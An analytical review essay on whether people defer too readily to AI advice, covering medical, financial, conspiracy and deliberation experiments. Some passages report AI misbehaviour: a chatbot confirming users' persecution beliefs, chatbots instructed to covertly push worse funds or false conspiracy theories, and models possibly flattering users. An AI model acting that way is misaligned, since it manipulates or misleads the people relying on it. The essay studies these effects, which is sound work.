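These results suggest that much over-reliance happens because people don't know how good the adviser is. Their deference is then less blind than "surrender" implies, but that is little reassurance when the advice is about careers, diets or flood barriers, where people may not learn the correct answer for years, if ever.

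### Doctors with the evidence in front of them

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with physicians to test whether professional knowledge protects people from deferring to AI too readily. An AI system labelled fictitious patients as either highly sensitive or not very sensitive to a treatment. The labels were wrong, because all the patients responded alike. The doctors treated a series of patients and saw the results, so they had the information to discover the error.

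In one experiment, the medicine worked moderately well for everybody. The doctors judged it highly effective for patients labelled "highly sensitive" and moderately effective for the rest, as the lead author explains in DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026). In the other experiment, patients recovered just as often without the medicine, but the doctors made the same mistake. They did about as badly as lay people in an earlier study by the same team.

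This limits how far the encouraging evidence about feedback applies. Jones and colleagues told their students the correct answer after every conversation, while the doctors had to infer it from a pattern of recoveries. In practice, feedback is usually closer to what the doctors received.

The doctors, however, were estimating how well a treatment worked, not switching from one decision to another. Viñas attributes their error partly to causal illusion, the tendency to see a cause where there is only coincidence. People had that tendency long before AI, and a wrong label from a senior colleague might mislead them just as much.

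Radiologists have shown a similar weakness in a task closer to their daily work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones.

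A long run of similar cases may encourage people to stop checking the AI's advice. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* compared several experimental designs and found signs that common ones produce more over-reliance. Repetition could have this effect on someone reading 50 mammograms in a row, but hardly on someone making a single decision about a flood budget.

Medical studies also show how much a raw count of followed errors can overstate an AI's influence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI's wrong suggestion was hidden from them, doctors still made the same error in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Seeing the suggestion may have added about 16 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically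 significant, and most of the 29 matching errors would probably have happened anyway.

Not all clinicians defer to AI, either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations. It contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists, judging images in their own specialty, relied mainly on their own judgment.

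### Conversations outside the laboratory

In experiments, researchers set up the AI to be wrong, while data from ordinary use show how often worrying exchanges happen without such staging. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could leave the user less in charge of their own beliefs and choices. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote whole personal messages that users apparently sent word for word.

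Severe forms of disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample. The rate was substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over time. Users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. This fits the laboratory finding that people feel more confident after consulting an AI even when it misleads them.

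The low rate does not contradict the high switch rates in experiments, because most chatbot conversations involve no disagreement with an expert. Someone could also drop a surveyor's advice after a polite exchange with a chatbot about plaster without showing any severe sign of disempowerment.

Sharma and colleagues also measured potential, and a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. The rate is per conversation, not per person, so a heavy user may run into the problem more often than "one in a thousand" suggests. The rise over time could reflect a change in who uses the assistant and for what, as well as any change in how much people depend on it. The analysis is useful evidence that the pattern found in the laboratory also occurs in real use, but it can't be used to estimate a rate of over-reliance.

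### When following the AI is the better policy

The main objection to the view that people defer to AI too readily is that following an AI is sensible if it is right more often than the alternative. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice, and Marcoccia and colleagues write that following AI advice is usually rational. They chose questions that the AI would get wrong to rule out wise delegation as an explanation for the results.

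That design shows how much following the AI hurt participants' results, but it doesn't show that they were foolish to follow it. They didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe its answer to a question about a turtle. Several newer models that the researchers tested got most of the same questions right, although all of them got the hardest one wrong.

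Shaw and Nave's own figures show how forgiving the arithmetic can be. Their chatbot was right about half the time, and average accuracy with it was about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. If participants kept following right and wrong answers at the same rates, a chatbot would need to be right only about 36% of the time for people to break even:

0.36 × 71.0 + 0.64 × 31.5 = 45.7

Participants gained more from the AI's right answers than they lost from its wrong ones, largely because many of them would have got the problems wrong without its help.

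When the alternative is an expert recommendation, the bar is higher. Take 100 people who accept the experts' answer to a yes-or-no question and then hear an AI argue for the opposite one. Let 57 of them switch, as in the flood-budget experiment, and suppose that they switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. If *s* is the switch rate and *p* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, then:

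final accuracy = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*)

With an AI that is right in 20% of disagreements, this gives 0.57 × 0.20 + 0.43 × 0.80 = 0.458, or 46%. With one that is right in 80%, it gives 0.57 × 0.80 + 0.43 × 0.20 = 0.542, or 54%.

| Out of 100 disagreements | AI right in 20% | AI right in 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 46 | 11 |
| Kept a wrong answer (under-reliance) | 9 | 34 |
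| Final accuracy | 46% | 54% |
| Accuracy if everybody stayed with the experts | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy if everybody switched | 20% | 80% |

A switch rate of 57% can't show by itself that people defer too much, because the same behaviour is mainly over-reliance with the weaker AI and mainly under-reliance with the stronger one. People would have done far better to ignore the weaker AI. With the stronger AI, the 43 who stayed with the experts account for most of the errors, so more switching would improve the outcome.

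Whether people defer too readily depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the experts, which can be very different from how often it is right overall. Suppose experts are right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Only the experts are right on 9.5% of questions (0.95 × 0.10), and only the AI is right on 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). They therefore disagree on 14% of questions, and the AI is right in 32% of those cases (4.5 ÷ 14). A user who knows from experience that the AI is right 90% of the time would still be wrong about two-thirds of the time if they sided with it against these experts.

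People could also do better than always switching or never switching if they switched mainly when the AI was right. Suppose the AI is right in half of disagreements, and people switch in 90% of those cases but only 24% of the others. The overall switch rate is still 57%, but final accuracy is 83%, compared with 50% if people switched equally often whether the AI was right or wrong.

The evidence that people can tell when an AI is arguing for something false is mixed. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, on questions that students felt unsure about, the assistant persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, which is no real difference. In their fourth experiment, on questions that people felt sure about, an AI persuaded them 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones, a gap just short of statistical significance.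 Some knowledge of the subject seems to help, but someone who is relying on an expert's judgement may know very little about it.

To test whether people rely on AI too much or follow it sensibly, researchers would need questions with known answers, real expert recommendations, and an AI whose record against those experts they could vary. They would report separate switch rates for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. They would also tell some participants how often the AI had been right in past disagreements with the experts. If people follow the AI sensibly, those told that the experts were usually right should mostly stop switching, and those told that the AI was usually right should switch more. If people simply defer to the AI, this information should barely change how often they switch.

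## The view that people respond to arguments, whoever makes them

Someone who changes her mind after hearing a new argument has not necessarily deferred to anybody. The woman who approved the flood budget had read only the experts' case. If the chatbot then gave her reasons to think the risks were exaggerated, rejecting the budget may have been sensible.

The view that people respond to arguments, whoever makes them, combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that the source matters little, so the same words should persuade about as many people whether they come from a person or an AI. The second is that people respond to reasons, so good reasons should persuade more people than bad reasons or none. The evidence for the first claim is better than the evidence for the second.

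### What the flood-budget experiment left out

Yazan and colleagues suggest in their summary that an AI assistant is more likely than an expert to persuade people. Their design can't show this, because the experts gave only one written assessment, while the assistant answered questions and spoke last. The researchers also never asked people about the budget before they read the assessment, so nobody knows how many people the experts persuaded.

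The experiment had no group that decided twice without the assistant. It also had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, so the data can't separate the effect of the arguments from any effect of hearing them from an AI. Participants also didn't hear the experts reply, although the experts were best placed to point out flaws in the assistant's case.

The wording may also have encouraged people to change their answers. The assistant ended each answer by urging them to re-evaluate the budget. The second approval question began "After interacting with the assistant", and the confidence question included an instruction to update their score based on the conversation. Some people may have taken this as a hint that the researchers expected a different answer.

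The researchers asked participants whether they would approve the recommended budget "as is". Suppose the experts recommend £10 million, and the assistant convinces a participant that £8 million would be enough. She has to answer no, although she still accepts most of the experts' case, and the data don't distinguish her from someone who would now spend nothing. The researchers could have told these two people apart by asking how much money to set aside.

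These objections are based on the design, and the switch rate might have been just as high without these features. Average confidence fell by only seven points, even though the confidence question contained the clearest invitation to change. This counts against the idea that participants were trying to please the researchers.

### An adviser with a hidden side

Participants also didn't know that the assistant had instructions to argue against the experts. If they thought it was impartial, its opposition to the budget gave them a reason to doubt the budget, whatever its arguments were.

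Suppose a participant thinks there is a 70% chance that the budget is reasonable. She believes that an impartial assistant would criticise a reasonable budget 20% of the time and an excessive one 80% of the time. After hearing it criticise this budget, she should revise her 70% to:

(0.70 × 0.20) ÷ (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.37

The assistant's criticism alone lowers her confidence in the budget to 37%, before she has weighed any of the arguments. If she knew that the assistant would criticise any budget, the criticism itself would not be evidence against this one, and she would have only the arguments to go on. Because she doesn't know this, she can reason well and still be misled.

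People discount a chatbot's argument when they know its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 among people who saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, whose notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

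The plain label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said so afterwards. They lacked information about its purpose. The result makes it plausible that hiding the assistant's stance contributed to the switch rate. It doesn't show how many people would have kept the flood budget if they had known the assistant's instructions, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured attitudes and disclosed several things at once.

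### Two funds and a paid adviser

The experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closest to comparing an AI with a person. Participants chose between two investment funds, one of which was always better. Some had no advice, while others could chat with an AI or a human adviser.

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to pay into an index fund every time. The rest went into a savings account without interest. Investors then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who pays in *x* units per period, the final value is a common growth factor multiplied by:

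- provider A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91
- provider B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97

The growth factor is the same for both providers, so the index's performance can't change which one is better. Provider A is better for payments up to 66 units, and provider B is better for anything higher. For example, payments of 45 units give 39.1 with A and 37.8 with B, while payments of 100 units give 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B.

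The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random, and left it to find its own arguments. When they asked it neutrally in 1,000 test cases, it identified the better provider 99% of the time. They presented the same chatbot to some investors as a neutral AI adviser and to others as their bank's. Investors with the bank chatbot knew that their choice could earn a bonus for another participant, who played the bank, but not which choice would do so.

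The human advisers were also participants. They earned £2.50 if their investor chose the provider they had to promote, and investors knew about this bonus on the same terms.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
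| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

Investors chose only once, so these figures aren't switch rates, but the group without advice allows a rough comparison. When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, it steered away about 46% of the people who would otherwise have chosen well (29.3 ÷ 63.7). Lay advisers steered away about 23%.

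The results partly support the claim that the source matters little. Ordinary people who stood to earn a commission also moved investors in both directions, by about 15 or 16 points, so human advice can lead people into a bad choice too. Presenting the chatbot as the bank's made no significant difference.

But the AI influenced people more than human advisers did. The fairest comparison is between the bank chatbot and the lay advisers, because investors knew about a financial interest in both cases. The share who chose well was 9.9 points higher with the chatbot when the advice was good and 13.6 points lower when it was bad. If the source doesn't matter, the chatbot's arguments must have been more persuasive than the lay advisers'.

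The professional advisers' results suggest that skill was at least part of the difference. Their treatment differed from the lay advisers' only in how the researchers recruited the advisers, so any extra influence presumably came from what they wrote. The professionals closed a little over half of the gap between the lay advisers and the chatbots, but the figures are imprecise because this treatment had only 200 investors. When the advice was bad, the two chatbots together beat the professionals by only 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. A summary by the University of Bayreuth, *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), therefore goes too far in saying that AI was more persuasive than human financial advisers throughout the study.

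Disclosing the bank's interest had no effect, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure halved persuasion. One likely reason for the difference is that their notice named the position the chatbot would argue for, whereas the investors didn't know which fund the bank preferred. The investors had reason to be wary but couldn't tell in which direction to correct the advice.

### What made the AI more persuasive

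Greubel and colleagues searched the chat transcripts for an explanation of the AI's advantage. Investors sent about as many messages to the AI as to human advisers, usually just one. Both gave clear recommendations at similar rates, and their arguments were mostly about fees, which came up in 90.8% of the AI's conversations and 80.5% of the human advisers'. Neither these differences nor standard measures of tone and style explained the advantage.

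The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each transcript was, from 1 to 9, without telling it who the adviser was. The AI's advice averaged 6.22 and human advice averaged 4.73. Each extra point on this scale was associated with a 6.6 percentage point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. After the researchers adjusted for this score, the AI's advantage shrank from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2 and was no longer significant. When they also adjusted for tone and style, the AI had a significant advantage of 6.3 percentage points.

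This fits the idea that the AI argued better, but the evidence is weak. The rater was the same model that wrote the AI's advice, and it may favour its own style, although a model from another company gave similar results. The score also doesn't show what was better about the AI's messages. Greubel and colleagues acknowledge that the label and the content varied together, so investors may have trusted the AI partly because it was an AI.

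*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger project that directly adjusted the AI's side of the conversation. It compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. In text conversations about British policies, AI shifted attitudes by about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The debaters shifted them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

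The researchers then made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, with about 55 words per message instead of 294 and a delay of about a minute and a half. Its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval of about 1.7 points either way. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and once the researchers adjusted for it, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly.

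This is the best evidence that an AI's advantage comes from what it writes rather than from its being an AI. It gives less support to the idea that people weigh reasons. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They may have treated a long list of points as a sign of a strong case, or each extra point may have raised the chance that they would find one convincing.

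The number of claims can't fully explain the result in Harborview, where the assistant's arguments contained no factual claims. It may also explain attitudes better than decisions. In the petition experiments described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues found that how much people felt they had learned from a strategy predicted how much it changed their attitudes (a correlation of 0.85), but not how many of them signed (−0.16).

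### The same words from a different source

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a more direct test of whether the source matters, in which people read the same policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label. Around nine in ten believed the label they saw. Support for the policies rose slightly less with the AI label than with the human one, but the difference was not significant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a similar finding by Boissin and colleagues that, in live conversations, an AI was about as persuasive when people believed it was human as when they did not.

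Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, varied the arguments as well as the source. In May 2023, they asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. The researchers credited it either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", and either included a few sentences of argument or cut them. These are the shares who then said that pushing him was right:

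| Advice | ChatGPT, with argument | ChatGPT, without | Moral adviser, with argument | Moral adviser, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger | 70% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Don't push him | 27% | 23% | 18% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect in every version. Its source made no significant difference, as the view predicts. But whether the advice came with an argument made no significant difference either, which goes against the view.

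Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that lets them settle it, then justify their choice. People who followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice rated it more plausible than did people who followed the same words from the moral adviser, even though they saw ChatGPT as less of a moral authority.

Jones and colleagues found the opposite about arguments in the experiment described in the previous section, where a conversation changed more than twice as many correct answers as a one-line message did. The tasks may explain the difference. A few stock sentences about sacrificing one life for five add little to what people can come up with on their own, while an assistant that discusses a physics question can offer new reasons and answer objections. The flood budget resembles the physics questions because participants knew nothing about Harborview except what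 the experts and the assistant told them. But it also resembles the trolley problem, because it had no correct answer and participants may have been relieved to get a recommendation.

### Arguments for and against a conspiracy theory

If people weigh reasons well, a chatbot should be able to persuade them of a truth more easily than of a falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory. The researchers' fact-checking system classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

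| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

In the first two experiments, the model was not significantly more persuasive on average when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. In the first, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

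Telling the model to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by more than half but left its power to debunk them almost intact. The drop was partly because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Even when it complied, its effect was about a third smaller than the standard model's.

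People do respond to the content of an argument, since fewer of them came to believe something false when the case for it was built from accurate claims. But they can't check the claims during the conversation. Accurate claims can also mislead when a model selects suggestive facts and leaves out their context.

In the fourth experiment, the results varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2, given the same instruction, mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

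Costello and colleagues also come closest to testing what happens when experts reply. After the model had argued for a theory, participants learned that it might have lied, and an AI rebutted the model's false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

That suggests some of the people who rejected the flood budget would have sided with the experts again after a good reply. The comparison is loose, because the Harborview experts could only have offered another opinion, while these participants were told that their first adviser had made things up. But having the last word wasn't enough by itself. In the fourth experiment, the same kind of correction also followed conversations in which the model had argued against a theory, and the drop in belief persisted.

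These experiments had no human persuaders, and every participant had a persuasive conversation with an AI. For comparison, the researchers relied on earlier work in which people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs. The results therefore show how people respond to an AI's arguments, but not whether they would respond the same way to a person's.

### Comparing AI conversations with human deliberation

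Most people who consult a chatbot have never used one instructed to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied more ordinary conversations and compared the results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material on an issue, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers record participants' opinions before and after.

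The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers instructed the models to act as discussion partners, not to argue for a side.

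Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This association was significant for the questions about American policy and for those about chatbots, but it didn't appear among people who had talked about travel. Discussing an issue seems to push average opinion in a similar direction whether people talk with an AI or with other citizens and experts, as we would expect if they respond to the considerations themselves.

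Deliberation brought participants' opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale. After the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out and the gap between the parties had not narrowed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do, but didn't test this.

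They also caution that similar shifts in opinion can come from different processes. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the source, because the polls took place between 2019 and 2023 with different people, and deliberation combines reading, discussion and expert answers. It also provides little evidence about one-sided advice like that of the Harborview assistant, which resembled one of the competing experts in a deliberative poll speaking without the others present.

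### Separating the arguments from the AI

A better version of the flood-budget experiment would have everyone read the experts' assessment and make a first decision, then assign them at random to one of these groups:

| What happens before the second decision | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| A chat about travel | Shows how many people change their answer without any advice |
| One line from an AI recommending rejection | Measures deference to an AI without arguments |
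| The same line, credited to a person | Measures deference to a person without arguments |
| A conversation with the AI | Combines the arguments with the AI label |
| The same conversation, with the AI presented as a person | Keeps the arguments and removes the AI label |
| A conversation with the AI, then a reply from the experts | Takes away the AI's last word |
| A conversation with the AI after reading its instructions | Removes the hidden stance |

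The researchers would also ask how much money to set aside, so that someone who wants a slightly smaller budget doesn't count as having abandoned the experts.

Suppose 10% of people switch after the chat about travel, 20% after one line from the AI, 57% after the conversation with the AI, and 50% after the same conversation with what they are told is a person. The arguments would raise the switch rate by 37 points over the AI's bare recommendation, while the AI label would raise it by only 7 points over the same arguments from a supposed person. If only 25% switched after talking to the supposed person, the label would add 32 points, and the view that the source matters little would be wrong.

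Detecting small differences would require a large experiment. Researchers would need about 800 initial approvers in each of those two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 57%. If about 72% of people approved the budget at first, as in Harborview, researchers would need to recruit about 1,100 people per group.

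## The view that people still side with human experts

Participants in the flood-budget experiment still rated their confidence in the experts at 60 out of 100 after the assistant had argued against them. Many of those who rejected the budget may still have believed that experts know more than chatbots. If so, they would probably side with the experts when both sources made their case and they had to choose between them. The high switch rate would then be largely due to the experiment's design, in which the experts spoke first and never replied to the assistant.

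### Judging advice and acting on it

Much of the support for this view comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier experiments. Manhui Jin, Zhiyong Yang and colleagues report one in *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, published in the *Generative AI* special issue of the Journal of Public Policy & Marketing. They distinguish bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who have to accept or reject it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI advice, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice, a pattern the researchers call the human superiority effect.

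The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a research summary for policymakers, gives the example of health plans. People rate an AI's plan as highly as a person's when they don't have to act on it, but they are more likely to adopt a plan that a person recommends. The summary calls this effect strong but gives no figure.

The flood-budget participants had to decide, so the effect should have helped the experts. But Jin and colleagues also found that it weakens when a decision feels remote, for example because it has little personal relevance. *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* (Pal, Chua and Banerjee, 2025) cites a similar pattern in health. People were open to an algorithm's advice when they wanted information about somebody else, but had more confidence in doctors when they were the patients. The flood-budget decision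 concerned an invented city, so it had little personal relevance. People deciding about flood barriers for their own street might stay with the experts more often.

Other meta-analyses do report the size of the preference for humans, which is small on average. *Not all AI is created equal* pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that they responded less favourably to AI than to humans by 0.21 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who dealt with a human would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person who dealt with an AI about 56% of the time. The same analysis found more resistance to robots than to AI assistants, and its authors argue that resistance often depends on how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents*, which covers more than 119,000 people, also found a small but shrinking reluctance to accept AI. *Is artificial intelligence more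 persuasive than humans?*, by Huang and Wang, found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans across 121 randomised experiments.

These averages combine situations where people prefer the AI with situations where they prefer humans. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 people. In those studies, people favoured the AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for individual treatment. When either condition failed, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations. A city's flood budget doesn't require individual treatment, so people's preference there should depend on whether they think the AI is more capable. The homeowner with a crack in his wall wants advice specific to his house, so he would probably prefer the surveyor.

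Two other findings from the same meta-analysis support the human-expert view. AI did better on measures of attitude than of behaviour, which fits the difference between bystanders and decision-makers. It also did better when participants each saw only one source than when they could compare the two.

The humans in these analyses are not always experts, which probably makes people look less loyal to experts than they are. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* covers 129 datasets on how far people move towards advice. They moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. Nothing else about the participants or the task independently predicted how much weight they gave the advice. An expert should therefore have more influence than the ordinary people who often represent humans in this research. In *How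 People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions, but they were only judging the advice.

A general preference for human advice doesn't show what people do when an expert and an AI disagree. Pal and colleagues describe their 2025 experiment as one of the earliest to study this situation.

### A radiologist and an AI read the same scan

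The largest experiment on open conflict between AI and experts concerns lung cancer screening. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine they had just had a lung scan. Participants read the results in a medical record and in a transcript of a follow-up conversation.

The scan showed a small growth. One reading put it at 7 millimetres, with a 1 to 2% risk of cancer, and recommended another scan in six months. The other put it at 9 millimetres, with a 5 to 15% risk, and recommended a more detailed scan immediately. The researchers randomly varied which reading came from the radiologist and which from the AI, and asked participants which scan they wanted.

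| Radiologist recommends | AI recommends | Followed the radiologist | Chose the immediate scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | (no AI) | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Waiting | Waiting | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Waiting | Immediate scan | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Immediate scan | Waiting | 64.5% | 64.5% |

When the AI urged more testing than the radiologist did, the share who followed the radiologist fell by 15 points. Madanay and colleagues asked for only one decision, but the group without AI makes a rough switch rate possible:

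(63.0 − 47.9) ÷ 63.0 = 0.24

The share of people who rejected the radiologist's advice rose from 37% without an AI to 52.1% with one, so the second figure greatly overstates the AI's influence. About a quarter of the people who would otherwise have followed the radiologist sided with the AI, compared with 57% who switched away from the experts in the flood-budget experiment.

The two rows with a disagreement are a better test of whether people favor the human expert, because participants read the same two recommendations with the sources swapped. If participants cared only about the recommendations, the immediate scan should have been equally popular in both rows. It was 12 percentage points more popular when the radiologist recommended it, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Across both rows, a modest majority sided with the radiologist (447 of 792 people, or 56%).

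Participants were also more likely to side with the AI when it urged more testing (52.1%) than when it advised waiting (35.5%). The obvious reason is that a missed cancer can be fatal, while an unnecessary scan is a nuisance. Once either source has mentioned a risk of up to 15%, the immediate scan looks like the safer choice, and in an imaginary case it involves no expense or inconvenience.

Madanay and colleagues conclude that radiologists may lose patients' confidence when they recommend less testing than the AI but may not when they recommend more. Their data support only the first half of that conclusion. When the radiologist recommended an immediate scan and the AI's reading was milder, 64.5% of participants followed the radiologist. That is close to the 63.0% who followed a radiologist working alone, but the lone radiologist had recommended waiting. The study had no group in which a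 radiologist recommended an immediate scan without an AI. If 80% of such a group had followed that recommendation, the AI's milder reading would also have reduced the share who followed the radiologist by about 15 points.

The averages also combine people who prefer different amounts of medical care. About 40% of participants were "maximizers", who generally prefer to do everything medically possible, and 19% were "minimizers", who prefer to do only what is necessary. Compared with people in neither group, maximizers agreed more with a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI did (by 0.82 points on a six-point scale) and less with one who recommended less (by 0.47 points). Some apparent loyalty to the radiologist, or deference to the AI, was therefore people siding with the recommendation that matched the care they already preferred.

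Minimizers did not follow this pattern. They agreed less with the radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI did, but not significantly more with the one who wanted less. The researchers suggest that minimizers may have thought the AI was more accurate, or that the AI's mention of a higher cancer risk may have made them more willing to have the scan. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it gave participants no information about either source's accuracy.

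In the flood-budget experiment, the AI argued for less precaution, as it did when it told patients to wait. If fear of the worse mistake always decided such cases, few people should have switched from the flood experts to the AI. But spending on flood risks left less money for other public services, which gave participants in Harborview a reason to want the experts to be wrong. The imaginary patients had no such reason, unless they disliked tests.

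People don't always prefer the more cautious verdict. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, an article on Springer Nature Communities, describes an experiment in which participants saw an employee refuse to help a selfish colleague. Two managers, one human and one AI, then gave opposite verdicts on the refusal. Participants preferred the AI's verdict only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. When the verdicts were reversed, they had no clear preference. In an earlier experiment, each participant saw only one manager, and whether that manager was human or AI made no significant difference.

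The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people see a human who approves of the refusal as endorsing revenge, and an AI that approves of it as applying a rule. Whether people prefer the human or the AI can therefore depend on the verdict. If an experiment tests only one verdict, researchers could easily mistake agreement with that verdict for trust in its source.

### Lower trust without a change of sides

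Disagreeing with an AI can damage an expert's standing even among people who follow the expert. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the radiologist to friends and family. The radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI scored 6.47 out of 10, compared with 7.24 for the radiologist working alone. Agreement from the AI did not significantly raise the score.

Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (2026) describes a similar loss in a live conversation. The researchers offered 135 US adults an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

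When CareBot disagreed with the doctor, participants thought the medical question was less certain and the doctor was lazier. When it agreed, they found the doctor's assessment more credible, unlike the participants in the radiology experiment. Both effects appeared only among people who thought Dr. Alex seemed human. The uncertainty increased most among those who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than people.

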